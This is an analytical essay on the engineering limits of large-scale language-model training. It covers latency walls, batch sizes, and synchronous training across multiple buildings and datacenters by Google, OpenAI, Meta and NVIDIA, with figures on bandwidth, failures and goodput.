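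The other option is a batch ten times as large, or 168 million tokens. Every copy would keep its 16 sequences and every step would still take six seconds, but the run would need fewer steps. The reduction depends on the critical batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated Bergsma and colleagues' results to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens. The same square-root rule gives about 100 million for Llama 3's data. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the run would then need 2.3 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, and it would finish 4.4 times as fast. That speedup is much better than a gain of a tenth, but more than half of the arithmetic would compensate for the oversized batch.

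### Larger groups of fast links

Llama 3 needed so many sequences at once partly because NVLink connected its GPUs in groups of only eight. The chips in a group can work on the same layer of the same sequence, but each group needs its own sequence to stay busy. The 16,384 GPUs formed 2,048 groups, and each batch had 2,048 sequences. Larger groups need fewer sequences for the same number of chips.

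NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs in one rack with NVLink. If 64 of them shared each layer of Llama 3, two racks could hold a copy of the model, which previously took 16 servers. The pipeline would then have two stages, and two sequences would be enough to fill it. A cluster of 131,072 such GPUs, eight times Meta's number, could train 1,024 copies on the same batch with a bubble of about 6%.

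With the larger groups, each chip would store parts of eight times as many layers and process an eighth as many sequences, so it would still take part in about a thousand tensor-parallel exchanges per step. At the NVLink speed of Meta's servers, these would take 0.6 seconds, the same as in Meta's run. With eight times the chips, computing time would fall from about five seconds to about 0.6 seconds. The run would therefore be only four to five times as fast as Meta's, if the network between racks could keep up.

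Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the benefit of better links by simulating H100s with all delays cut to a tenth, with NVLink speed between any two chips at the site, and with both changes.

| Hardware | Utilisation falls at (dense models) |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 FLOP |
| Delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed across the whole site | 4e29 FLOP |
| Both | 5e31 FLOP |

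Neither improvement alone gains much more than a factor of 20, because training soon reaches the other limit, but together they gain a factor of 2,500. A 72-chip rack is only a step towards the third row, because its chips still use slower links to reach other racks.

### Epoch AI's estimate and newer hardware

In a 2024 study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, Epoch AI estimated the latency wall at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. That range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2e31. The two estimates rest on very different assumptions whose effects largely cancelled out, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

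Epoch AI allowed nine months instead of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's three, and a batch of 60 million tokens instead of 4 million, based on rumours about GPT-4. Together, these changes let a run process 45 times as many tokens, which by itself would raise the maximum compute about 2,000-fold. But Epoch AI also assumed a minimum of 120 microseconds per layer instead of 36, and its largest model had far more layers, about 850 judging by its other figures. Its maximum was 6e31 FLOP if all the exchanges between layers stayed inside a server of eight GPUs.

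At that scale, exchanges between chips could not stay inside one server. In Epoch AI's example, 2,000 chips share each layer, and every exchange involves about 45 chips in 16 servers. This raises the delay to 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the maximum training run to 7e30 FLOP. The study suggested larger servers as a remedy, and a 72-chip rack could hold all 45 chips. The time saved would depend on the delays inside the rack. Epoch AI's formula for eight-GPU servers adds time for every chip in the server, and if the same were true of a rack, using one would save no time.

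Epoch AI considered the latency wall a distant problem. It expected runs of 2e29 FLOP to be possible by 2030, and expected power and then chip supply to be the first obstacles. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, a run of that size would be possible but inefficient, because it is ten times the size at which utilisation starts to fall on H100s.

Some of the assumptions behind these estimates are already out of date, most clearly the standard group of eight chips. Batches have also grown. DeepSeek-V3 used up to 63 million tokens per batch, according to Epoch AI. Even Llama 3's batch was 1.8 times as large as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline gives for a run of its size. The limits rise with the square of the batch size, so that difference alone would make them about three times higher.

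The links between racks have not kept pace with the chips. Epoch AI's figures for the GB200 NVL72 give each GPU a 400-gigabit connection outside the rack, the same as in Meta's cluster, but the chip is about 2.7 times as fast as an H100 (assuming both chips' speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic). As with the change from the A100 to the H100, utilisation starts to fall sooner when faster chips use the same network.

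Latency has also been hard to reduce. According to Epoch AI, it improved more slowly between 2017 and 2024 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction, to 0.9 microseconds per multiplication, is about the most possible with anything like present technology, because a chip needs much of that time just to read from its own memory. That reduction would raise the latency wall a hundredfold.

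## Gemini and GPT-4.5: early frontier runs across more than one cluster

Google had trained a frontier model, Gemini Ultra, at more than one site before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their limits. Gemini Ultra was the largest of the first Gemini family, announced in December 2023. The technical report *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, says the training used TPUv4 chips "across multiple datacenters". That could mean several buildings on one campus, but Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the training took place "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He would not say how many. Google had trained its previous flagship, PaLM-2, in a single facility.

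The strict form of the claim, that each training run takes place in one building, was therefore already false at Google by 2023. Meta later trained Llama 3 405B in one building.

### Splitting the model within pods and the data between them

Google installs its TPUs in large groups called pods, in which short-range links connect the chips directly to each other. For Gemini Ultra, Google used "model parallelism within superpods and data-parallelism across superpods". Each superpod was a TPUv4 pod of 4,096 chips. Model parallelism, which includes tensor and pipeline parallelism, splits one copy of a model over many chips. Each pod could therefore hold at least one complete copy, and only the data needed to keep the copies identical had to travel between pods. Meta arranged Llama 3's training the same way, with the heaviest traffic on the shortest links.

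Google connects much larger groups of chips with fast links, though. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the table's figures. The bandwidth listed is the total for a chip's six links in one direction.

| TPU generation | Year | Chips per pod | Bandwidth per chip inside the pod | Peak of the pod (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
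| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 300 GB/s | 1.1e18 FLOP/s |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 600 GB/s | 4.1e18 FLOP/s |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | 21.3e18 FLOP/s |

Meta's GPUs had 450 GB/s in each direction, but only within servers of eight. Each TPU in a TPU pod has direct links to only six neighbours, and data for a distant chip must pass through others, so chips that exchange a lot of data still need to be close together. If every chip in one half of a v5p pod sent data to the other half, each would get about 14 GB/s, less than the 50 GB/s that Meta's GPUs had across a pod of 3,072.

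A TPUv4 pod has only about as much peak compute as 1,100 H100s. Matching the GPUs in the Llama 3 run would take about 15 pods, so Google had to combine many pods to train a frontier model, wherever the pods were located.

Google didn't publish exactly how it divided the work of training Gemini, but it did for a much smaller model in *Gemma* (2024). It trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 16 pods of 256 chips each. Sixteen chips shared each copy of the model, so there were 16 copies in a pod and 256 in the run. Gradients travelled between pods over the ordinary datacenter network. The same arrangement works when the pods are in different buildings or towns, as long as the link between them is fast enough.

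Google's network was evidently fast enough for Gemini Ultra. The *Gemini* report calls its latency and bandwidth "sufficient" for ordinary synchronous training. A single program directed all the chips, and the compiler scheduled data exchanges in advance to overlap with computation as much as possible. The time per step reportedly varied very little.

### Training on while part of the hardware is down

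When a synchronous run spans several sites, a failure at one can stop them all. Google's first defence is to replace broken hardware within a pod. Optical switches with movable mirrors connect blocks of 64 chips and can rearrange a pod in about ten seconds to swap a broken block for a spare. Each group of four chips has a computer that controls it, and according to Jouppi and colleagues, without the switches each of these computers would have to work more than 99.9% of the time. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 of them, so if each worked exactly 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time.

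Google also kept spare copies of Gemini Ultra's training state in memory, and after a failure the system recovered directly from an intact copy. Meta's software instead restarted Llama 3 from a checkpoint. The *Gemini* report credits the in-memory copies with raising goodput from 85% to 97% in the largest job.

With Gemini 2.5, training no longer had to wait for failed hardware to be replaced. Google trained the models on v5p pods in multiple datacenters, again synchronously, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When a failure occurred, the system dropped the affected "slice", a group of TPUs within a pod, and continued with the others. This took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Training then ran at about 97% of its normal speed until the slice returned.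 Data parallelism makes this possible because the remaining slices still hold the whole model between them, so losing one only reduces the system's capacity to process data.

The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the rest, or two minutes in every hour, went to these reconfigurations, which would fit four interruptions an hour at 30 seconds each. At ten minutes each, four interruptions would have taken 40 minutes of every hour. The other half of the lost time came from rare cases in which the mechanism failed.

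The 97% figure also gives a rough idea of the size of the run. If speed fell in proportion to the chips lost, the run used about 33 slices. If each slice was a whole pod, that would be almost 300,000 TPUs, with peak performance equal to about 135,000 H100s. Slices can be much smaller than pods, so this total is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

Chips that silently produce wrong numbers were a separate problem. On earlier runs, finding one could take engineers many hours, and they then had to repeat all the steps it might have corrupted. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip, which usually identified a bad chip within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved a real hardware error, which is about one in every 6,700 steps of the run.

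Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and compare it with 97% for Gemini Ultra. This comparison makes Gemini 2.5 look somewhat better than it should, because the Ultra figure counts only time spent on useful new steps, while the Gemini 2.5 figure includes replays and rollbacks, which were about 4.5% of the steps computed. Excluding them gives about 89%, which is still good for a run with several failures an hour.

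None of these numbers measures how much efficiency Google lost by using several datacenters. *Gemini 2.5* attributes all non-computing time to failures, so Google probably counted a chip as computing while it waited mid-step for gradients from another datacenter. Such waits would lower utilisation, but Google published no utilisation figure for either run comparable to Meta's 41%.

### Google's campuses in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio

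Google has not disclosed which sites trained Gemini, how far apart they were, or how much bandwidth connected them. The most detailed outside account of the likely places is a SemiAnalysis report from September 2024, by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*. It describes two regions where Google's large campuses are close together:

- **Iowa and Nebraska.** Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles from each other, and Lincoln is about 50 miles away. SemiAnalysis put the combined capacity of Council Bluffs and Papillion above 500 megawatts in 2023, with a large part of it for TPUs.
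- **Ohio.** Google was developing three campuses around Columbus. The one in New Albany already had several generations of TPUs.

SemiAnalysis projected that the Ohio campuses would together reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025, and that the four in Iowa and Nebraska would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Even a campus finished on schedule may use much of its power for work other than a single training run.

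The distances within each region are no obstacle, since a signal covers 15 miles of fibre in about 0.1 milliseconds and 50 miles in 0.4. Patel and colleagues suggested that Google could also connect the two regions, which are about 1,100 km, or 5.5 milliseconds, apart. They were more doubtful about synchronous training from coast to coast, where a round trip takes at least 43 milliseconds. But Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) that a 50-millisecond delay between datacenters is tolerable if a step takes a couple of seconds and there is enough bandwidth. Dean seems right, at least if the exchange doesn't need many round trips in a row, because one 43-millisecond round trip is about 2% of a two-second step and less than 1% of a step as long as Llama 3's.

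Enough bandwidth is also fairly easy to get between neighbouring campuses. Permits and digging make up most of the cost of a fibre route, so companies tend to lay hundreds or thousands of fibre pairs at once. One pair carries about 25.5 terabits per second when it uses 64 wavelengths, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second signal. Two sites sharing the Llama 3 run would have needed about an eighth of that, or 3.2 terabits per second, in each direction.

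The campuses don't have to be the same size either. In an example from Patel and colleagues, one campus has 100,000 GPUs and another has 75,000. The smaller campus processes about 75% as much of the batch as the larger one, so both finish at about the same time, and the gradient average weights each campus by its share of the batch.

SemiAnalysis also reported that MegaScaler, Google's software for dividing up a training run, works across pods on a campus and across campuses in a region (within about 100 km). If so, the Gemini sites were probably close together. These runs would then be strong evidence that training isn't limited to one campus, but weak evidence that a company could pool sites across the country.

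### Why OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), credits Microsoft's Azure "supercomputers", in the plural. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, was more explicit in a company video about the training. As quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes on the video, he said OpenAI needed more compute, but "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", so the company "had to go to multicluster training".

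This supports part of the original claim. OpenAI used several clusters because it had run out of room in a single one, and getting past that limit took new engineering. Tootoonchian said the software used for GPT-4 could not have trained GPT-4.5 without changes, including to how it managed the state of the run.

The run was difficult in other ways too. At one stage it was projected to take about two more years, before fixes brought the estimate down. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same video, includes quotations about high failure rates early in the run, which fell as the team learned the new hardware. A bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, caused several seemingly unrelated problems. New hardware and rare bugs also cause trouble in a single building, so the use of several clusters does not explain all of these difficulties.

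The distance between the clusters is unclear. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, or about three to 15 times the 3.8e25 FLOP of Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI based the chip count on evidence about a single Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, so the "clusters" could have been buildings on one campus, each with its own network. Pilz and colleagues, however, counted OpenAI among the companies that had trained across campuses. OpenAI's statements are consistent with both accounts, so GPT-4.5 is good evidence that a run could outgrow one cluster in the engineers' sense, though it is poor evidence of how far apart the clusters were.

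In the same video, OpenAI's staff discussed whether anyone would ever train synchronously on 10 million GPUs. One of them expected a run of that size to happen but called it "semi-synchronous", because some parts of the system would not communicate with others. Google DeepMind has since developed a roughly similar method, Decoupled DiLoCo.

### Disclosures in 2026

Google and OpenAI have since disclosed more about networks inside a datacenter than about training between datacenters. Google's Virgo network connects more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one datacenter, according to StorageReview, about as many as in 15 Ironwood pods. It can carry 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the system. OpenAI published the specification of MRC, a networking technology that spreads traffic over many paths and bypasses failed links. OpenAI says MRC is needed because a single training step involves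 many millions of data transfers, and one late transfer can delay the whole job. OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* describes MRC as a network for GPUs in a single datacenter.

Larger networks of this kind let a company use more chips in a run before it needs a second site. We can't tell from them whether the companies trained their 2026 models at a single site. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 as their example of training across datacenters. Meta has disclosed more, including measurements of what happens to training traffic when it leaves the building.

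## Meta's runs across several buildings: Llama 4 and Muse Wonder

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in one building, then used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025. Li and colleagues, from Meta and Harvard, say that Meta has run jobs of this size across buildings ever since with high utilisation, but they give no percentage. Google trained across several sites earlier, but Meta has published much more about the network between its buildings and about what goes wrong, so its runs are the best-documented case of synchronous training across buildings.

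*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026), also from Meta, says a cluster that large has to span several buildings. The main shortages were power and cooling. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Meta made room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s by emptying five neighbouring datacenters, moving their work elsewhere, digging trenches for new fibre and designing robots to move the racks. That size fits the Llama 4 run.

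### The network between the buildings

Each building had several "AI zones", which correspond to the pods in the Llama 3 cluster, and could hold tens of thousands of GPUs. Switches at the top of each building's network connected it to the other buildings. These connections had oversubscription ratios of about 1:3 to 1:8, compared with 1:7 between pods in the Llama 3 cluster. Salpekar and colleagues give a ratio of 1:2.8 between buildings for the network they describe, the same as between two zones in one building. On that network, messages to another building took longer than messages to another zone in the same building, but had the same bandwidth available.

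The table shows how latency grew with distance, relative to a value of 1 for two GPUs in the same rack, and which kinds of parallelism Meta allowed on each path. Context parallelism splits a long sequence among groups of chips. Meta used it in the last part of the Llama 3 run.

| Location of the two GPUs | Relative latency | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | Tensor, context, expert |
| Different racks in one zone | 7 | Tensor, context, expert |
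| Different zones in one building | 15 | Pipeline |
| Different buildings | 30 | Data |

In production, the 99th-percentile latency was 40 microseconds within a building and 85 between buildings. A training step on 100,000 GPUs takes about 20 seconds, according to Salpekar and colleagues, so a thousand extra 45-microsecond delays in a row would add only 45 milliseconds, or about 0.2%.

Li and colleagues found that 11.3% of traffic crossed between buildings. Switches, which can mark packets when their queues get long, marked 0.05% of packets inside buildings but less than 0.01% of those between buildings. The links between buildings were therefore less congested than the links inside them, which is good evidence that Meta had provided enough bandwidth between buildings.

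### Data parallelism or a pipeline between buildings

With data parallelism between buildings, the buildings exchange only gradients and updated weights. The amount they exchange in each step depends on the number of weights, not on how much text the chips process. Most of the exchange happens while the chips are computing, as it did for Llama 3.

The alternative is to put some layers in one building and the rest in another, so every micro-batch crosses between the buildings in both the forward and the backward pass. If each server holds several separate pieces of the model, as in Llama 3, every micro-batch crosses several times.

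Llama 3 405B can illustrate the difference. Suppose Meta had divided that run evenly between two buildings, with the same batch of 16.8 million tokens. By the figures given earlier for its weights and layer outputs, the link would have carried roughly these amounts per step:

| Parallelism between the buildings | Data in each direction |
|---|---|
| Data | 2.4 TB |
| Pipeline, eight pieces of the model per server | 8.2 TB |
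| Pipeline, one piece of the model per server | 0.55 TB |

The pipeline Meta used would have needed more than three times as much bandwidth as data parallelism. A pipeline with one piece per server would have needed the least bandwidth, but its bubble would have grown from 12% to 94% of the working time.

A smaller batch favours the pipeline because halving the batch halves the pipeline's traffic but doesn't shrink the gradients. Li and colleagues tested this with a dense 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s. Data parallelism between the simulated buildings was faster with 44 micro-batches per step, the two arrangements were about equal with 22, and the pipeline was faster with fewer.

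The pipeline also has an advantage with mixture-of-experts models. Adding experts adds weights, and so gradients, but doesn't make a layer's output bigger. If the model in the example had ten times as many weights in the same number of equally wide layers, data parallelism would have to send about 24 terabytes in each direction, while the pipeline would still send 8.2. In tests with a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 128 H100s, the pipeline was the better choice once oversubscription went beyond 1:4. At 1:16 with 128 experts, it was 49% faster.

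Meta's cross-building jobs used expert parallelism, so they must have included mixture-of-experts models, but Meta still put data parallelism between the buildings. The two arrangements are about equally fast at ratios of 1:3 to 1:8, so this was a reasonable choice, though perhaps not always the best one.

### Tests with weaker and longer links

Meta expects to need millions of GPUs per run, in regions that may be more than 200 km apart. To test how this would affect training, Li and colleagues used separate H100 clusters with up to 500 km of spooled fibre between them. They reduced the bandwidth between two clusters by switching off up to 44 of the 48 links, which raised the oversubscription ratio from 1:1.33 to 1:16. For the dense model, they used a different cluster and limited the bandwidth in software.

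At 1:16, when the pipeline crossed between clusters, a step of the dense model took up to about 1.6 times as long as with full bandwidth. Using data parallelism between clusters instead was 28% faster. The mixture-of-experts model slowed down more with data parallelism, and its steps took roughly twice as long at 1:16 as at 1:1.33.

These tests used only 64 to 128 GPUs, so Li and colleagues also simulated a production run of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Bandwidth had a much smaller effect in the simulation. Even at four times the oversubscription of an existing Meta region, step times stayed within about 10% of the baseline, and the pipeline was at most 6.6% slower than data parallelism. One likely reason is that the production run used long sequences, which require more computation per byte of gradient.

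Latency had a modest effect in the same simulation as long as every packet arrived. Raising it from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to going from 10 to 200 km of fibre, made a step 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with a pipeline. But long links also lose more packets, and the loss rate between Meta's regions is over 20 times the rate inside a building. The usual protocol takes a round trip to notify the sender of a lost packet, and the sender then has to resend that packet and everything it sent afterwards. When the simulated network lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in latency made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with a pipeline.

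Long distances can also slow training when an exchange passes through many chips in turn. In a simulation with 1,024 copies of the model, the GPUs passed gradients and weights around a ring in small pieces, in 62 exchanges per step. With a delay of 1 millisecond between buildings, data parallelism made some steps several times as long. Jeff Dean's view that even 50 milliseconds is tolerable therefore depends on software that avoids long sequences of small transfers.

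Some network equipment is simply not designed for such distances. Packet spraying, which sends the packets of one connection over many paths, works well between neighbouring buildings. The network card has to keep track of every packet on its way, though, and one common NVIDIA card can track only 512 packets per connection. At 4 kilobytes each, that is about 2 megabytes. With a latency of 1,000 microseconds, the connection can carry

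2 megabytes ÷ 1 millisecond = 16 gigabits per second,

or a twenty-fifth of what a 400-gigabit port can do. Engineers can open more connections or switch to a method that keeps each connection on one path.

The 500 km tests on real fibre measured individual data exchanges, not whole training runs. The time most exchanges took grew in proportion to the distance, and large messages used the link better than small ones. A 2-gigabyte all-reduce needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

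### How much better settings can help

The best arrangement depends on the model, the batch and the network, so Li and colleagues wrote an optimiser, ScaleAcross Explorer, to search for it. From these inputs, it estimates how long a step would take under many combinations of settings, including the number of pipeline stages, the number of layers in each piece of the model, and the kind of parallelism between buildings. The table compares its choices with the settings Meta's engineers had used in production.

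| Test | GPUs | Reduction in step time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model on the testbed | 128 | 8.93% to 54.39% |
| Dense model on the research cluster | 64 | 0.12% to 64.62% |
| Simulated production run | 100,000 | 1.04% to 8.10% |

The much-quoted figure of 64.62% is a maximum, from a small dense model that trained 2.83 times as fast on a badly oversubscribed network after the optimiser replaced settings that suited neither the network nor the small batch. For the production run, the engineers had already picked the best kind of parallelism between buildings, and the remaining gain of at most 8.10% came from using fewer pipeline stages inside each building. Better settings can therefore make training much faster on a poor network, but they offered little improvement on Meta's actual network.

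One useful technique was to add up the gradients within each cluster and then exchange only the totals between clusters. At 1:16 oversubscription, this made steps 6.83% faster than the ordinary method. At moderate oversubscription, it was slightly slower. It also takes more memory, which required smaller micro-batches.

Li and colleagues considered only methods that give mathematically the same result as training in a single cluster, so that Meta's model developers could look for bugs without wondering whether the network software had changed the training. This excluded low-communication training, which they say they will consider once it is ready for production.

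### Muse Wonder at the Prometheus site

Meta trained its newer models at Prometheus, its site in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, including older datacenters and quickly built temporary structures, connected by miles of fibre. Two years earlier, the site was running ordinary web traffic. Meta used the completed first phase to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026.

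Most of the links in this network are faster than those used to train Llama 3. NVLink connects the GPUs in groups of 72. In the GB200 version that Meta chose, each GPU also has two 400-gigabit ports instead of one, which provides much of the extra bandwidth the faster chip needs.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an additional layer of switches, called backend aggregation, that connects the networks of different buildings, even when those networks are of different types. Techstrong.it, another trade publication, puts its capacity at 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair of regions. The lower figure would let 20,000 GPUs send data at full speed at once. It is also 5,000 times the minimum of 3.2 terabits per second that two sites would have needed to share the Llama 3 run.

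Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for the pretraining of Muse Wonder and above 90% for its reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. On average, the GPUs worked for about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. For a run on 100,000 GPUs, this means an interruption every

47,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.47 hours, or 28 minutes.

The table converts Meta's other figures in the same way.

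| Run or measurement | GPU-hours between interruptions | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Later job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 28 minutes |
| Prometheus after further fixes | more than 54,000 | 32 minutes |
| Meta's target | 100,000 | 60 minutes |

The GPUs at Prometheus are not much more reliable than those in the Llama 3 run, despite two years of work, but the hardware is new and more complicated. ServerNews (2026), in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta*, relays Meta's figures for the early days of the site, when 8,000 GPUs had around 1,000 interruptions a day. That is one every minute and a half, which would make a large synchronous run hopeless. Within a year, Meta reduced the number to about 11 a day. (Even 11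 a day works out at one per 17,000 GPU-hours, far more often than in the Muse Wonder run, so the two figures probably cover different jobs or periods.)

Salpekar and colleagues report the figures for both 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs, which imply almost three times as many interruptions per chip in the larger cluster. Evidently, something besides the number of chips also affects how often a run stops.

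The links between buildings don't appear to be the main problem either. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, network switches and cables caused 5% of the interruptions, while the GPUs' main memory caused 23%. Wrong numbers were rarer but took longer to deal with. They caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

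### Restarting one group instead of the whole run

Salpekar and colleagues measured how long a full restart, like those in the Llama 3 run, takes on 98,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement could take five minutes if the job had to request all its GPUs again, but keeping a few GPUs on standby nearly eliminated this wait. Setting up the connections between the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The first step after a restart took several minutes because the software had to load data and prepare its programs again.

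Recovery took up to ten minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left as little as eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. On 32,000 GPUs, the same method had lost only 3% to 5% of the time.

Meta's remedy is to divide the run into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a complete set of the model's weights and located within one building. Only these groups exchange gradients over the links between buildings. When a GPU fails, recovery proceeds as follows:

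1. The other groups notice that data has stopped arriving. They wait up to 60 seconds, about three normal steps, before treating the group as lost.
2. The remaining groups agree on who is still present and continue to train without the failed group, using less data per step.
3. The failed group replaces the broken hardware and restarts.
4. While the others compute their next step, it copies the current weights from them. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, receives the same total as everyone else, and so finishes with identical weights.

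The group then takes part normally. Si and colleagues describe an earlier form of this system, in which a central coordinator signals the healthy groups to continue. Google's method of dropping a "slice" during the Gemini 2.5 run uses the same principle.

Standard communication software for GPUs can't add or remove participants without a restart, so Meta's engineers used the servers' CPUs to manage connections. They also tested the control software on CPUs before the GPU cluster was ready. With 100,000 GPUs, determining which groups were healthy initially took nine seconds, which the engineers reduced to 0.7.

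In the test on 98,000 GPUs, a failure stalled the healthy groups for three minutes instead of ten, and Salpekar and colleagues put the effective training time at 80%. Losing three minutes out of every 18 would leave 83%. The difference may come from losing the missing group's own capacity, which is a tenth to a twentieth of the run. Smaller groups would reduce that loss, but every group has to store the full training state, which takes up memory.

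Leaving out a group also changes the training slightly, because some steps process less data than others. In experiments with 256 GPUs, this caused some variation during training but had no significant effect on the quality of the final model. That is encouraging, but the test was small for a method intended for 100,000 GPUs.

### Spare chips and the price of reliability

Meta also keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each group at Prometheus as spares, leaving 64 in use at any time, according to ServerNews. Without spares, a single broken GPU could take the other 71 out of the run. A failure still stops the computation, but the software can swap in a spare that already has a fast connection to the rest of the group.

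If the Muse Wonder run used 100,000 GPUs, its goodput of over 85% means that it lost at most about four minutes to each interruption. Full restarts of ten minutes would have reduced goodput to 65%, so a run of that size would have needed a faster way to recover.

Goodput may not account for the spares, which make up 11% of the GPUs. If Meta calculated it only for the GPUs in use, the installed GPUs spent about 76% of their time on useful steps. This is still a good result for a machine interrupted every half hour.

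Lee and colleagues say that Prometheus will grow to about a million GPUs, "all functioning in lockstep". At the latest failure rate, a run on all of them would be interrupted every 3.2 minutes. If each failure still stalled the other groups for three minutes, hardly any time would be left for training. Even at Meta's target of 100,000 GPU-hours, the run would stand still half the time. A synchronous run of that size needs much shorter stalls as well as more reliable hardware. (Google DeepMind has simulated goodput with a million chips for Decoupled DiLoCo, which relaxes the need for lockstep.)

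### From the building to the region

A single building no longer limits the size of a synchronous run at Meta, but the buildings used must be close enough for short, high-capacity links, on one site or within one region. In the simulation of a dense model, the network penalty for using several buildings was at most about a tenth of the step time. Failures cause a larger loss, most of which would also occur with 100,000 GPUs in a single building.

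The evidence is weaker beyond one region. Meta's production runs used links at the short end of the range that Li and colleagues studied, where 10 km is typical. Li and colleagues' results for hundreds of kilometres come from simulations and tests of single exchanges. Consistent with this, Meta is concentrating a million GPUs in and around New Albany, where they can work on one run, even though it would be easier to find power for many smaller sites.

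## Synchronous training over long distances: NVIDIA's 1,000 km test and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Meta's production runs stayed within one region, so they can't show whether a synchronous run would work over a thousand kilometres. NVIDIA tested this in 2025 by training one model fully synchronously across two distant cities. Epoch AI designed a larger hypothetical run, also fully synchronous, that would use 23 sites and a 10-gigawatt power supply.

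### Nemotron-4 340B in Chicago and Virginia

Nemotron-4 340B is a language model with 340 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than Llama 3 405B. NVIDIA trained it first on 3,072 GPUs in a single Oracle datacenter in Chicago as a baseline, then on 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, so training across two sites ran at just over 96% of the single-site speed.

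A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the two sites. A thousand kilometres of fibre accounts for only about 10 milliseconds of that, so the cable probably took a much longer route than a straight line, and the network equipment may have added some delay.

The software kept tensor, context and expert parallelism inside each datacenter. As in one of Li and colleagues' tests, each site first added up its own gradients, and only the totals crossed the long link. Each site also stored a full set of the extra numbers needed to update the weights, so both could make the same update without sending updated weights over the link. This took more memory than training at a single site, where one set could have been spread over all 3,072 GPUs.

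NVIDIA's software also split the exchange into pieces and sent each piece while the GPUs were computing or exchanging data within their own site. The remaining 4% loss presumably comes from transfers that did not overlap with this other work.

NVIDIA's account gives neither the batch size nor the bandwidth of the link, so any estimate of how demanding the test was is partly a guess. If the GPUs were H100s, the baseline speed would be about 770,000 tokens per second, and a batch of 4 million tokens would take about five seconds. Sending a 32-bit gradient of 1.36 terabytes during the backward pass would then require about 3 terabits per second, roughly what splitting Llama 3 between two sites would need. A 4% loss would be 0.2 seconds per step, or the time of about ten round trips.

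The test used a small number of GPUs for a frontier run. This matters because adding chips shortens each step unless the batch grows too, even though it doesn't increase the traffic between sites. With 100,000 GPUs and the same 4 million tokens, a step would take 0.16 seconds, and a single round trip would take 13% of that time. The result therefore applies to a frontier cluster only if the batch grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips. NVIDIA also didn't report how long the two-site run lasted or how often it failed, so the test is good evidence about speed but not about reliability.

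### A simulation that seems to disagree

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for the same distance in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*. They work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and they simulated training two GPT-3 models on up to 8,192 GPUs split between two datacenters. When the datacenters were less than 10 km apart, nearly all the communication overlapped with computation. At 1,000 km, the 175-billion-parameter model took about 26 times as long to train on H100s as it did at 0.3 km, and about four times as long on the slower A100s.

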